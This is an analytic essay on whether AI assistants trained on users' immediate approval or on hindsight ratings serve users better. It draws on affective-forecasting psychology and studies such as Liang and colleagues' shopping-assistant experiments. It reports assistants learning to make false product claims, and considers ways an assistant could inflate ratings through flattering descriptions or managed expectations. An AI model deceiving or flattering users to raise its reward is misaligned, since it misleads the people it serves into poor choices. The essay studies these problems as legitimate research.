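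| What the assistant says | What the customer buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has 8K resolution | B | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| C is the cheapest that certainly has it | C | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The honest answer scores below 1 because B might have been suitable and cheaper. The unfounded claim scores slightly higher than the honest answer on immediate approval, but 1.54 points lower in hindsight. An assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate feedback did tell the customer that B had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight recommended C.

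They argue that the world model needn't be accurate for this to work, because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant has no reason to distort them. That is true, but the mistakes can still differ between decisions. If the world model predicted that nearly every television with an unspecified resolution had 8K, B would have the higher hindsight value, and the assistant would learn to sell B. Every user would be exposed to this ranking error because they would all share one simulator.

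Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal as the evaluator sees more of the future. Suppose each month counts for 90% as much as the month before. After $N$ months, the part of the future that the evaluator hasn't seen can account for at most a fraction $0.9^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference between two answers. That is 25% for $N = 12$ and 2% for $N = 36$. The proof assumes that the evaluator judges what she has seen by the user's true preferences, apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who misjudges how an outcome feels.

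### Simulated shops and 200 shoppers

The first experiments used language models in place of people. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the evaluator and the world, and the assistants were smaller Llama models. In each shop, the assistant could see the features and prices of three items, while the customer had to ask about features. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and tested the assistants on 1,200 new cases. The table gives the results for the smallest assistant, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

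| Training method | Evaluator saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | A simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | An outcome simulated by the small assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | The conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | A simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Leaving without buying is worth 0, so customers would have done better to walk out than to talk to either assistant trained on immediate feedback. PPO, which trains a reward model and keeps generating new answers for it to score, left customers significantly worse off than DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. This is expected if searching harder for highly rated answers turns up more overrated ones. Results were nearly as good with the weaker world model as with the stronger one, which supports the argument that the simulation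 can be rough, at least when the only question is whether a television has a feature.

In simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice, training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility. Training on hindsight again reversed the fall in utility. Some of the honesty gained from hindsight training carried over to unrelated tasks. On the hallucination tests in the TrustLLM benchmark, an assistant averaged 0.44 before training in the shop, 0.43 after training there on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training there on hindsight.

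For the human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios with a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on simulated hindsight. Participants picked questions from a short menu, read replies the assistant had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Afterward, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it. The regret rate comes from that last choice.

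| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

With about 100 people in each group and ratings that varied by about a point, the gap of 0.05 between the immediate ratings could easily be due to chance. A company that compared the two assistants by thumbs-up would have seen no meaningful difference, although one was selling people the wrong products. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among people who had used the hindsight-trained assistant, but not reliably among people who had used the other one.

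These effects are large and come from real people, but the models were small even for 2025, and there were only ten scripted scenarios. Half the participants finished within five minutes, so what Liang and colleagues call long-term satisfaction is how people felt moments after reading one more line of text.

They also report a case in which hindsight training failed. A customer choosing among three dishwashers needed one with adjustable racks. The assistant named one for $950 and didn't mention another for $770 that also had them. She bought the expensive one and learned from the simulated outcome only that its racks were adjustable, so she had no reason to complain. An evaluator who saw the details of all three machines would have caught the omission, and Liang and colleagues did try this kind of full hindsight in simulation. But real users usually learn only about the option they took,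 as when a person who is content in her new city doesn't find out that her old employer would have matched the salary.

### Outcomes that the rater still has to imagine

Participants in the human study learned whether a product met a requirement the researchers had given them. So the study is good evidence that people approve of answers because they predict facts wrongly, and that showing them the facts corrects this. It doesn't test whether people mispredict their feelings, or whether training on hindsight would help if they do.

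An assistant can influence affective forecasts as well as factual ones. On their project page, Liang and colleagues warn that it can increase its reward by manipulating an evaluator's beliefs or emotions. Their formula covers only the beliefs, since $u(o)$ is the same whatever the assistant says. To include feelings, replace it with $\hat{u}_y(o)$, how good the user expects the outcome to feel after reading answer $y$:

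$$F(y) = \sum_o q_y(o \mid d)\,\hat{u}_y(o).$$

Suppose two answers both tell the woman to take the job and give the same facts, but the second adds a paragraph about swimming before work and eating lunch outdoors in March. The added paragraph raises her forecast for life in the new city from 7 to 8. When she gets there, her life there is a 5.8 whichever answer she read. Training on immediate approval rewards the added paragraph, and a fact-checker would not object to it because everything in it is true.

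An assistant may reinforce users' optimism about their future without being rewarded for it. A conference poster by Tai, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans*, reports that people tend to be positive when they ask about their own future, and that language models match the emotional tone of the question. Tai and colleagues suggest that this could reinforce unrealistic optimism, but they measured the tone of questions and replies, not whether anyone's forecast changed.

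If the woman rated both answers a year after moving, based on how she felt then, she would rate them equally, and the extra paragraph would add nothing to the score. Simulated hindsight would have the same effect only if the simulation included her feelings. If an evaluator learns from it only that the user moved, that the job matched its description and that the beach is ten minutes away, she still has to imagine how it feels to live with those facts. She is likely to picture the beach and forget the laundry, just as the user did. The simulation has then replaced $q$ but left $\hat{u}$ unchanged.

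The world model could instead predict that the user will have swum twice since May and will rarely think about her salary. The world model is then making the affective forecast, so the method depends on how accurate that forecast is.

### Asking people who have already been there

Hindsight can come from the user's own later report, a simulation of that report, or other people's experience. Some people who have already taken jobs in other cities could say how it went.

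| Source | What it can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own later report | Her factual and affective forecasts | It comes late or never, and much else has happened since |
| A simulated outcome | Factual forecasts, and affective ones if the simulator can predict feelings | Every user shares the simulator's mistakes |
| Reports from others who made the same choice | Affective forecasts, and facts that are similar for everyone | People differ, and those who chose to go differ from those who stayed |

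*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) provides the best-known evidence for the third source. In the first experiment, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his age, hometown and favourite film. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, rated, Time reported, on a scale from 1 to 100. After predicting, each woman also saw the information the other group had started with, so they all knew the same things before the date.

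The stranger's rating was a better guide than the profile, halving the gap between forecast and experience, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Yet 75% of the women thought the profile would have led to the more accurate forecast, and 84% would have preferred it for predicting a future date. The women enjoyed the dates more than they had expected, so flattering profiles don't explain the result. Only 25 women made forecasts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

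The second experiment had 88 participants. Each student wrote a story, expecting another student to use it to assign them one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of the types before predicting how they would feel about being assigned each one. The other half learned only how one other student had felt when given the least flattering type. Everyone then received that type. The forecasts based on another student's feelings had 63% less error than those based on the descriptions. A separate group of students wrongly expected the descriptions to be more useful.

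A stranger's report can reflect parts of an experience that people overlook when they imagine it, an advantage the speed dates don't show. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes a 2006 study in which people received a prize and then did a tedious task. Those who knew what the prize was predicted their later feelings badly, probably because they thought about the prize and ignored the task. Those who knew only how someone else had felt afterwards predicted accurately, since that person's report already reflected the boredom of the task. A report from someone who has moved to the new city would likewise reflect everyday chores such as laundry.

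MindBlog's *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009) reproduces the condition that Gilbert and colleagues attached to their advice. Another person's report is the better guide when people differ little and imagination errs a lot, and the worse guide when the opposite is true. The condition can be made exact. If people's feelings about an outcome vary around their average with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $m$ strangers' reports will typically miss a new person's feeling by

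$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{m}}.$$

If $\sigma = 1.5$ and a person's own forecast typically misses by 2 points, her forecast is slightly more accurate than one stranger's report, which misses by 2.1 points, but less accurate than the average of 20 reports, which misses by 1.5. The woman with the job offer would struggle to find 20 people who had made the same move, but a company with millions of users might be able to. The reports don't have to come from people she knows. In a later project funded by the US National Science Foundation, the researchers repeated the result in Korea and found that strangers' reports were as useful as friends', although people expected friends' reports to be better.

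Getting users to believe the reports would be harder. Walsh and Ayton asked 591 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine having a chronic illness for a year and to predict their happiness on a 9-point scale. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis, some were told only that ten people with the condition had reported an average happiness of 6.5, and some got both. People given only the figure predicted the most happiness, those given only the description predicted the least, and those given both came in between. Even those given only the figure predicted less than 6.5. Because participants only imagined being ill, Walsh and Ayton used 6.5 as the measure of accuracy. The study is therefore better evidence that people discount other people's experience than that they are wrong to do so.

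A developer can avoid the discounting by using the reports in the reward instead of in the answer. The assistant would then learn to recommend moves that had worked out for similar people, whether or not the user found their experience convincing. But the user might give that advice a thumbs-down because she thinks she's different from other people. An assistant trained this way could therefore lose an A/B test based on immediate approval even if it gave better advice.

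The movers would also have to be compared with people who stayed. People who moved to the coast probably include more keen swimmers than people who considered moving and stayed, so the movers' happiness overstates what the move would do for an average user. Asking more movers doesn't remove that error.

### Language models as forecasters of feeling

A language model may not forecast feelings better than users do, even though it is trained on far more accounts of moves, illnesses and breakups than any person could collect. Its training data also includes what people expected of those events, so it could have learned their mistakes. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models also make some mistakes of their own.

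Models are good at recognizing what people feel in a situation. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56% for people. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (2026) finds that GPT-4's ratings of 48 emotions and related qualities agree closely with those of 519 people who had been shown emotional videos and images. But neither study covers forecasts of how often people will have a feeling or how long it will last, which are the forecasts people mainly get wrong.

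Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave ten language models a gambling task that Charpentier and colleagues had given to people. The people had rated gains and losses about equally strongly. Eight of the nine models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, rated gains more strongly than equal losses, and the ninth did so for sums above about £2. On average, Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom. If such a model simulated how a user felt after a gamble, the simulation would make risky advice look too good, whereas immune neglect would lead people to think the advice was worse than it was.

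The models' ratings also depended on how many outcomes they saw at once. When they rated each sum separately, the strength of the feeling hardly grew with the amount. For two models that Marks and Vollberg studied in detail, it rose roughly with the sum to the power of 0.2 or a little less. When the same models rated all the sums together, the power was between 0.87 and 0.98. With a power of 0.2, winning £12 feels 1.6 times as good as winning £1, and with 0.95 it feels 10.6 times as good. Charpentier and colleagues estimated a power of 0.43 for people's actual feelings, which makes it 2.9 times as good. So the models responded too little to amounts when they saw one sum and far too much when they saw several. A developer who asked a model to compare two simulated outcomes side by side would get the second error, which resembles distinction bias.

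Marks and Vollberg asked the models to answer in the first person, and a model asked to predict a particular user's feelings might answer differently. The bias toward gains largely disappeared when the models chose between gambles, so advice based on a model's choices can differ from advice based on its ratings.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) reports another test, in which four models used survey answers from people in 64 countries to predict each person's satisfaction with life on a 10-point scale. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression. They exaggerated the harm of unemployment and poor health, and three of the four exaggerated the benefit of education, but they underestimated the effect of income and of feeling free to run one's own life.

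Some of these errors look like the focusing illusion, since unemployment and illness are conspicuous misfortunes that people also overrate. The error about income is in the opposite direction. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the models relied on how closely words are associated in text, so a factor that people write about often gets a large weight regardless of how much it matters. All four models were small or inexpensive, and companies have since replaced them. The regression also learned from thousands of people's answers to the same survey, which the models did not. In that respect, its lead over the models supports using real reports.

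Two further studies show why a simulated evaluator needs to do more than match people's judgments. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and GPT-5.4 which life they would prefer in pairs of life stories. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But these choices reveal decision utility. If most people overrate the life with the higher salary, a model that predicts their choices well will overrate it too, and a simulated evaluator built on that model would pass the error into training. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) found that, for programmes that help people change their health habits, simulated responses from language models were about as useful for training as human raters' predictions, but both differed from what participants actually did. The proposed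 explanation is that imagining a behaviour differs from carrying it out, a problem that imitating human raters more closely would not fix.

A developer could instead train the simulator on what happened to people. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) did this with a German survey that has followed the same people for decades. The researchers turned 65,606 lives into written sequences of events, such as finishing school, changing jobs or having a child, and trained a language model on 80% of them. For lives it hadn't seen, the model correctly predicted both the next event and the age at which it occurred in 35.3% of cases, more than twice the rate of the best standard method. When Liu and colleagues gave it a person's events and asked for yearly life satisfaction scores, it reproduced the drop after a medical diagnosis and how that drop changed over time.

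This combines simulation with other people's reports and comes closest to what hindsight training would need, but it isn't ready for that use. The model produces one future at a time with no estimate of uncertainty, and its 20 kinds of event don't include moving house, so it couldn't simulate the move to the new city. It also learned which events and feelings go together, not what would have happened to one person had she chosen differently.

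None of these studies directly tests whether a model or the user better forecasts the feelings the user later reports. Moeck and colleagues found that participants' forecasts of their negative feelings over the coming week were 0.89 standard deviations higher than the average of the ratings they gave during that week. A model could make better forecasts than these just by adjusting for people's tendency to exaggerate. To be useful in training, it would also have to predict which of two options would feel better to the user.

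### Few labels, late, and with many possible causes

If simulators can't yet be trusted to simulate users' feelings, developers still need some reports from real users. But even immediate ratings are hard to trace to a particular answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes training chatbots in a live product, where users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and then gave one to the concrete answer it had made possible. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favored long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when the assistant was saying good night, and the model gave too much weight to how happy they had seemed earlier. The developers decided not to use such signals as a direct reward and kept them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers. Ratings given a year later will be even harder to trace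 than those delayed by a few messages.

A year after asking about the job, the woman has consulted the assistant on a hundred other matters, talked to her sister and got a new manager. A randomized comparison of answers would average out such influences, but it takes many users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ in ratings with standard deviation $\sigma$, a study needs roughly $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ people in each group. In the earlier example, staying was worth 0.2 points more than moving. If later happiness varies with a standard deviation of 2 and everyone follows the assistant's advice, the study needs 1,600 replies per group. If the answer changes the decision of only three users in ten, the difference shrinks to 0.06 points and the study needs about 17,800 replies per group. That would provide one comparison between two kinds of answer, whereas Liang and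 colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train a shopping assistant.

The users who reply are also a self-selected group. Those who were badly let down may have stopped using the assistant, and those who are delighted with their new life may have no reason to open it.

Companies could get more data by watching what users do. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users' reactions, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when she can check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions instead of guessing at their meaning. For future work, it suggests learning from actions such as purchases, returns, repeated requests and cancellations. A polite customer may thank an assistant that has failed her, but she won't buy anything. A returned coat or a cancelled booking can also reveal a problem she couldn't have seen during the conversation. The proposal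 is untested, and it suits shopping better than personal advice. Someone who regrets moving to another city, for example, may stay only because she has signed a lease.

Advertisers have dealt with late outcomes for longer. Someone who hasn't bought a product a day after seeing an advertisement may still buy it a week later, so a system that has already counted the advertisement as a failure may learn from a wrong label. *DMRL* (2026) describes one approach, which is to predict the long-term result from early signals, using past experiments in which both are known. An AI company could follow a few thousand users for a year and learn how their one-week ratings relate to their one-year ratings. If enthusiasm for sunny cities fades, unlike enthusiasm for short commutes, the predictor could learn to discount it. The company could then train on one-week ratings corrected in this way.

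Such a predictor goes out of date as the assistant changes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives an example from machine-learning research, in which one model proposed experiments and another predicted how well they would turn out. At first, a fixed predictor was about as reliable as one that the researchers kept updating with real results, but it became less reliable as the proposing model changed. Keeping the predictor current is harder for an AI company, because the newest one-year outcomes always come from advice given by a year-old version of the assistant.

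In a simulation, developers can remove the uncertainty about causes by rerunning the same situation, which they can't do for the woman who asked about the job. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a simulated business in which a language model makes daily decisions. The researchers can restore the business to its state on a given morning and let the model continue from there four times, with the same random events each time. Any difference in the final results must then come from the model's decisions.

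This 2026 work therefore trains on delayed outcomes that are easy to count, such as money, clicks and experimental scores. None of it trains an assistant on how users felt months after taking its advice. Because direct training needs so many examples, a developer with a few thousand user reports of this kind would probably get more from using them to check and correct a simulator. Any errors in the reports would carry over into the corrected simulator.

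## Whether the same mechanisms distort the later rating

The fourth premise of the argument for hindsight is that later ratings err less than immediate ones. When the woman with the job offer rates the advice again after a year, she knows whether the firm is sound and how an ordinary weekday feels, so she has much less to predict. But she still has to remember the year, judge it, and decide how much of it to credit to the assistant. Coping, attention, passing states and expectations can distort each of these steps.

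### Coping can excuse poor advice

Immune neglect means that people leave coping out of their forecasts, but a year after a disappointment, most of the coping has already happened. If the job turned out badly, the woman may have decided that it toughened her up, or that every firm in the industry is just as chaotic. These explanations ease her disappointment, but they also give her less reason to blame the assistant.

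Suppose one answer recommends a good job and another a poor one, and coping gradually closes 80% of the gap in how the two jobs make her feel. She rates the advice by how she feels at the end of the year.

| | Good recommendation | Poor recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| How her days would feel without coping | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Average of her days over the year | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Rating of the advice after a year | 7.0 | 6.4 |

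Over the year, the good recommendation was worth 2 points more than the poor one, but the ratings differ by only 0.6. By the sample-size formula used earlier, with a standard deviation of 2, a developer would need 16 replies per group to detect a 2-point difference and about 180 to detect a 0.6-point difference.

A defender of hindsight can rightly reply that recovery is a real part of how she lived the outcome, which is why the second row shows 5.0 instead of 4.0. A developer who ignored her recovery would be repeating the forecasters' mistake. This defense is also stronger the longer the outcome lasts. If she stays in the poor job for ten years and feels 6.4 from the second year on, her days average about 6.3, so the rating is nearly correct as a measure of how she felt. It still leaves out the first bad months and any lost savings or damaged health that she has learned not to mind.

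Coping can't reverse the order of two answers if it is proportionally the same for both, but some outcomes are easier to come to terms with than others. Gilbert and Ebert's photography students liked their prints less when they could still exchange them. Suppose a third answer recommends a job with a right to return to the old one, and her days there average 5.5. If she keeps wondering whether to go back, she may end the year at 5.8 and rate this advice below the poor recommendation, even though it gave her a better year. Flexible advice may therefore get too much immediate approval and too low a rating in hindsight. If she never needed the right to return, the later rating would also leave out the protection it gave her.

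People may also credit an adviser with satisfaction they produced themselves. *The illusion of external agency* (Gilbert et al., 2000) reports three experiments that gave some participants the chance to talk themselves into liking what they got. These participants were especially likely to conclude that someone else had influenced their choice of partner for the better, understood their taste in music, or meant well in giving them a stuffed animal. A user who has come to accept a dull job may similarly conclude that the assistant understood her.

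Bad outcomes can have the opposite effect. *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* found that participants were more likely to suspect that another person had influenced a gamble when they lost than when they won, although they knew that both results were equally likely. The two findings are compatible if people blame an adviser while a loss still hurts and credit the adviser once they have recovered. They would then rate the same advice lower after a month than after a year. This remains a guess, because neither set of experiments had participants knowingly follow an adviser's advice.

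### A follow-up question directs attention to the advice

A follow-up question that mentions the advice can revive the focusing illusion. In the earlier example, the move made the woman's ordinary days 0.4 points worse. If the company asks, "How good was our advice to move?", she may give half her attention to the salary, which adds 4 points, and half to the absence of her friends, which subtracts 3. Averaging the two, she would conclude that the move made her life 0.5 points better. She has learned from living in the city exactly how good the salary feels and how much she misses her friends, but she still gets the total wrong because the question changed how much weight she gives to each.

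A study of drivers shows how much a question can do this. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) gave a new car as an example of a purchase whose pleasure people may overestimate. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, compared three ways of asking about that pleasure. Students predicted how they would feel while driving a BMW, a Honda Accord or a Ford Escort. Some car owners said which car they drove and then how they usually felt while driving it. Other owners described how they had felt on a recent trip before saying which car they drove. The table shows the average intensity of ten positive emotions on a scale from 0 to 6. The figures for owners are estimates based on the market value of their cars.

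| Question | BMW | Accord | Escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' prediction | 4.53 | 3.10 | 1.91 |
| Usual feelings, university staff | 4.99 | 4.21 | 3.38 |
| Usual feelings, web survey | 4.88 | 4.19 | 3.50 |
| Latest commute, university staff | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| Latest long trip, web survey | 2.16 | 2.29 | 2.42 |
| Latest drive just for fun, web survey | 4.83 | 4.46 | 3.97 |

Owners of more valuable cars said they usually enjoyed driving more, as the students had predicted. But on a recent trip, the car's value made no reliable difference. With fewer than 80 people in each of these two groups, the study could have missed a small effect, but the estimates were in opposite directions. The purpose of the trip mattered more. In the web survey, people driving to a leisure event averaged 3.08, and those commuting to work averaged 2.11. The car did matter when people drove for fun and presumably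 had it on their minds.

Richer people own more expensive cars and may differ in other ways, but that would not explain why the car's value mattered for one question and not for another. Schwarz and Xu attribute the difference to how quickly feelings fade from memory. A driver can recall this morning's commute in some detail, but when asked how she usually feels, she has to rely on the same general knowledge about cars that she would use to make a forecast. Her memory then seems to confirm the forecast, so she learns nothing from her actual drives.

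Immediate approval and a hindsight rating may agree because the advice was good, or because the user based both on the same beliefs, so agreement alone doesn't establish that immediate approval is a valid measure. Schwarz and Xu describe a similar pattern for indulgences such as an expensive meal. People expect to enjoy an indulgence more when they have a good reason for it, and later remember enjoying it more, but at the time they enjoy it just as much without a reason. An assistant that supplied a flattering justification for a treat could therefore score higher on both ratings without making the treat any more enjoyable.

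A company could avoid drawing attention to the advice by copying the order of the questions in the driving study. It would ask the woman how she felt during particular parts of yesterday, without mentioning the move, and only then ask about the advice. It could then compare users who had been randomly given different answers. As noted earlier, this measure needs many users and captures little of benefits such as insurance. A direct question is better for checking whether the assistant got the rent wrong, because thinking about the rent won't change what it was.

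### A temporary state during the experience

Projection bias makes a person judge a future outcome by her present state. In attribution bias, she judges an outcome by the state she happened to be in when she experienced it. Olssen and Rafey (2020), in *Recitation 10*, teaching notes for an economics course at MIT, set the two formulas side by side. If $s$ is the state in which a person will next experience $c$, and $s_0$ is the state in which she last did, her valuation is

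$$\hat{u}(c,s) = (1-\gamma)\,u(c,s) + \gamma\,u(c,s_0).$$

The number $\gamma$ measures the bias, from 0 for a person with no bias to 1 for a person who assumes the next experience will be just like the last.

Haggag, Pope and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice*, tested this by manipulating thirst. They randomly assigned participants to drink either three cups of water or half a cup. Everyone then mixed a drink of milk, orange juice and sugar, drank it, and rated how enjoyable it was on a 7-point scale. The thirstier group rated it higher, reasonably enough, since thirst does make a drink more pleasant. The error appeared later, when neither group was especially thirsty. Those who had been thirstier the first time were still more willing to have the drink again, as if the drink itself, rather than their thirst, had made it more enjoyable.

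Haggag and colleagues also studied thousands of visitors to an amusement park. People whose latest visit had coincided with pleasant weather were more likely to say they would return and more likely to do so. A university index in China lists the article as retracted without giving a reason, but the article also has a record under a second identifier, so the retraction notice may concern a duplicate.

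*Attribution Bias in Major Decisions* (Haggag, Patterson and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in a more important decision, the choice of a college major. It used records from the US Military Academy at West Point, which sets first-year students' timetables. Students whose compulsory course in a subject began at 7:30 a.m. were roughly 10% less likely to major in that subject than those who took it later in the day. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Lifelong Decisions Based on a Momentary Mood*, the data covered more than 18,000 students, and each additional class just before a course reduced the chance of majoring in its subject by about 12%. The effect persisted after the researchers accounted for grades, which suggests that tired students were not avoiding subjects only because they had done badly in them.

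The students seem to have blamed the subject for the effects of the hour. A user could blame advice in the same way. If an assistant suggests learning Spanish before work or the guitar after dinner, she may come to dislike Spanish because she is always half asleep when she studies it. The guitar would then get the better hindsight rating, even if she would have preferred Spanish had both been at the same hour. If the assistant also chose the hour, part of the blame is fair, but the developer can't tell from a single rating which part of the advice to change.

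Olssen and Rafey give an example of how large the bias must be to reverse a preference. Running is worth 10 to a woman in cool weather and 5 in hot weather, while going to the gym is worth 7 and 6. If she last did both in the heat, in cool weather she values running at $10-5\gamma$ and the gym at $7-\gamma$, and wrongly prefers the gym if $\gamma$ is above 0.75. If she last ran in the heat but went to the gym on a cool day, she makes the same mistake if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. Attribution bias is therefore most likely to reverse the order of two answers when one was tried under worse conditions than the other.

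The drink and the amusement park visit were single experiences. A person who has held a job for a year has done it while tired, rested, cold and warm, so much of the effect of these states on her rating should average out unless her first impression persists. Attribution bias therefore probably affects later ratings of restaurants and holidays more than ratings of careers.

The user's mood on the day of the follow-up question also affects her rating. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 1983 study in which people who had just written about a happy experience reported more satisfaction with their lives than those who had written about a sad one. A later rating is therefore still subject to a passing mood, though not the one in which she asked for advice. This is still an improvement, because people tend to seek advice when they are upset, whereas a company can choose the day of a follow-up at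 random.

### Hopes against which the user judges the outcome

The assistant's answer also leaves the user with an expectation. Let $v$ be how good the outcome is, $f$ how good she expected it to be, and $h$ her later rating. A simple way to include the expectation is

$$h = v + \lambda\,(v - f).$$

If $\lambda$ is positive, disappointment lowers the rating. If $\lambda$ is between −1 and 0, the rating is pulled partway toward the level she expected. The table shows both cases for the woman's life in the new city, which is worth 5.8 whatever the assistant told her.

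| What the answer led her to expect | Rating if $\lambda = 0.25$ | Rating if $\lambda = -0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.25 | 6.35 |
| 7 | 5.50 | 6.10 |
| 5 | 6.00 | 5.60 |

Liang and colleagues argued that an assistant can raise its hindsight value only by changing what the user decides, but this table shows two other ways. With a positive $\lambda$, the assistant would learn to promise little, provided the user still followed the advice. That would discourage glowing paragraphs about lunch outdoors in March, but would also reward understating the benefits. With a negative $\lambda$, the glowing paragraphs would still raise the user's rating a year later.

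There is evidence for both signs of $\lambda$. *Reference Dependence and Attribution Bias* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) reports an experiment in which people did one of two tedious tasks, one more unpleasant than the other. Some knew in advance which they would do, and others got theirs by chance. Hours later, participants said how willing they were to do their task again. People who had got the easier task by chance were more willing than those who had expected it, and people who had got the harder one by chance were less willing. They seem to have treated their relief or disappointment as information about the task, which is what a positive $\lambda$ would produce.

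Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022) model what happens when people keep learning in this way. If losses affect them more than gains, they come to undervalue options in proportion to how much the results vary, and tend to abandon some that are worth keeping. Someone who took an assistant's advice to go freelance would then rate it below advice to take an equally good steady job, because the disappointing months would count for too much in her memory. In the model, anyone who benefits from a good evaluation also has a reason to manage expectations.

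The July 2026 study *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* tested the effect of expectations about the assistant itself. Each of 162 people used one of six models from the GPT and Claude families, after a page introduced it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. They rated the model again after three tasks, such as writing a message to an employer. The quality of their work depended on which model they had used, not on how the page had introduced it.

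Before the tasks, people given the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those given the unflattering one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it, which fits a negative $\lambda$. An increase of one standard deviation in how well people felt the model had met their expectations went with a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in ratings of usefulness and ease of use, and 0.50 in ratings of intelligence. The same increase in the quality of the work went with changes of −0.01 and 0.11, neither reliably different from zero.

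These figures probably understate how much quality matters. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. A noisy measure of quality will predict ratings poorly even if people notice quality. When people report that the model met their expectations, they may also be saying little more than that they liked it. The lasting effect of the description is firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned it at random, but they followed people for only one session.

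The two experiments may differ because people can easily tell when a task is unpleasant, but they find a model's usefulness harder to judge and so fall back on what they expected. Morewedge and colleagues (2010) note that judgments generally move towards a standard of comparison. People see a contrast only when they attend to both things at once and find something the two have in common. If so, a user will feel more let down when the follow-up reminds her of what she had hoped for. A company that wants to know how she is doing should therefore not show her the old forecast before asking.

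An evaluation that relies on hindsight should still record the user's forecast at the start. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav argue in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* that people misremember their predictions and so fail to notice how wrong they were. A user who says after a year that the job is "about what I expected" may be misremembering what she expected.

### Which errors waiting removes, keeps and adds

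Whether a later rating is more accurate depends on which of these errors is large for the advice in question.

| Error | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|
| Mistaken fact, such as a wrong rent | Removed if the user finds out; users who act on false beliefs often don't |
| Anger or excitement when asking | Mostly removed, though the user has some other mood when she answers |
| Overestimating how long a disappointment will last | Removed for the option she took |
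| Exaggerating a difference between two visible options | Mostly removed, because she lives with only one |
| Overweighting a conspicuous feature | Kept if the question brings the feature back to mind |
| Excusing poor advice after coming to terms with it | Added |
| Blaming or crediting the advice for a temporary state | Added |
| Judging the outcome by how far it met her hopes | Added, in either direction |

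The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for facts and passing moods, where a user can often correct the original mistake within days. It is least plausible for a lasting decision with one conspicuous benefit, because the rating question can make the user overweight that benefit again (the focusing illusion) while coping hides the drawbacks.

A developer can't tell from two ratings alone which case applies, because either could be wrong if they disagree and both could be wrong even if they agree. A third measure would help if it did not depend on the user's opinion of the advice. In the job example, the developer could sample her feelings on ordinary days without mentioning the move, and check separately whether the salary and hours matched what the assistant had told her. It could also give similar users one of two answers at random and see which does better on the third measure.

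| Immediate approval favours | Hindsight rating favours | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Waiting removed a forecasting error |
| A | A | The two ratings share an error, such as attention to the salary |
| B | A | Waiting added an error, such as an excuse for poor advice |

Two further random assignments would narrow down the causes. The company could ask half of the users about the advice before asking about their feelings, and the other half afterwards. The difference between the two groups would show how much the question changes the answer. The company could also describe the same option modestly to some users and warmly to others, as long as both descriptions were true. Later ratings from those who took the option would then give an estimate of $\lambda$, provided the two descriptions persuaded similar people.

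The explanations in the table also assume that the third measure covers what the user cares about. If she moved to be near her sick father, she might feel worse on ordinary days than if she had stayed, even though both of her ratings correctly favoured the move.
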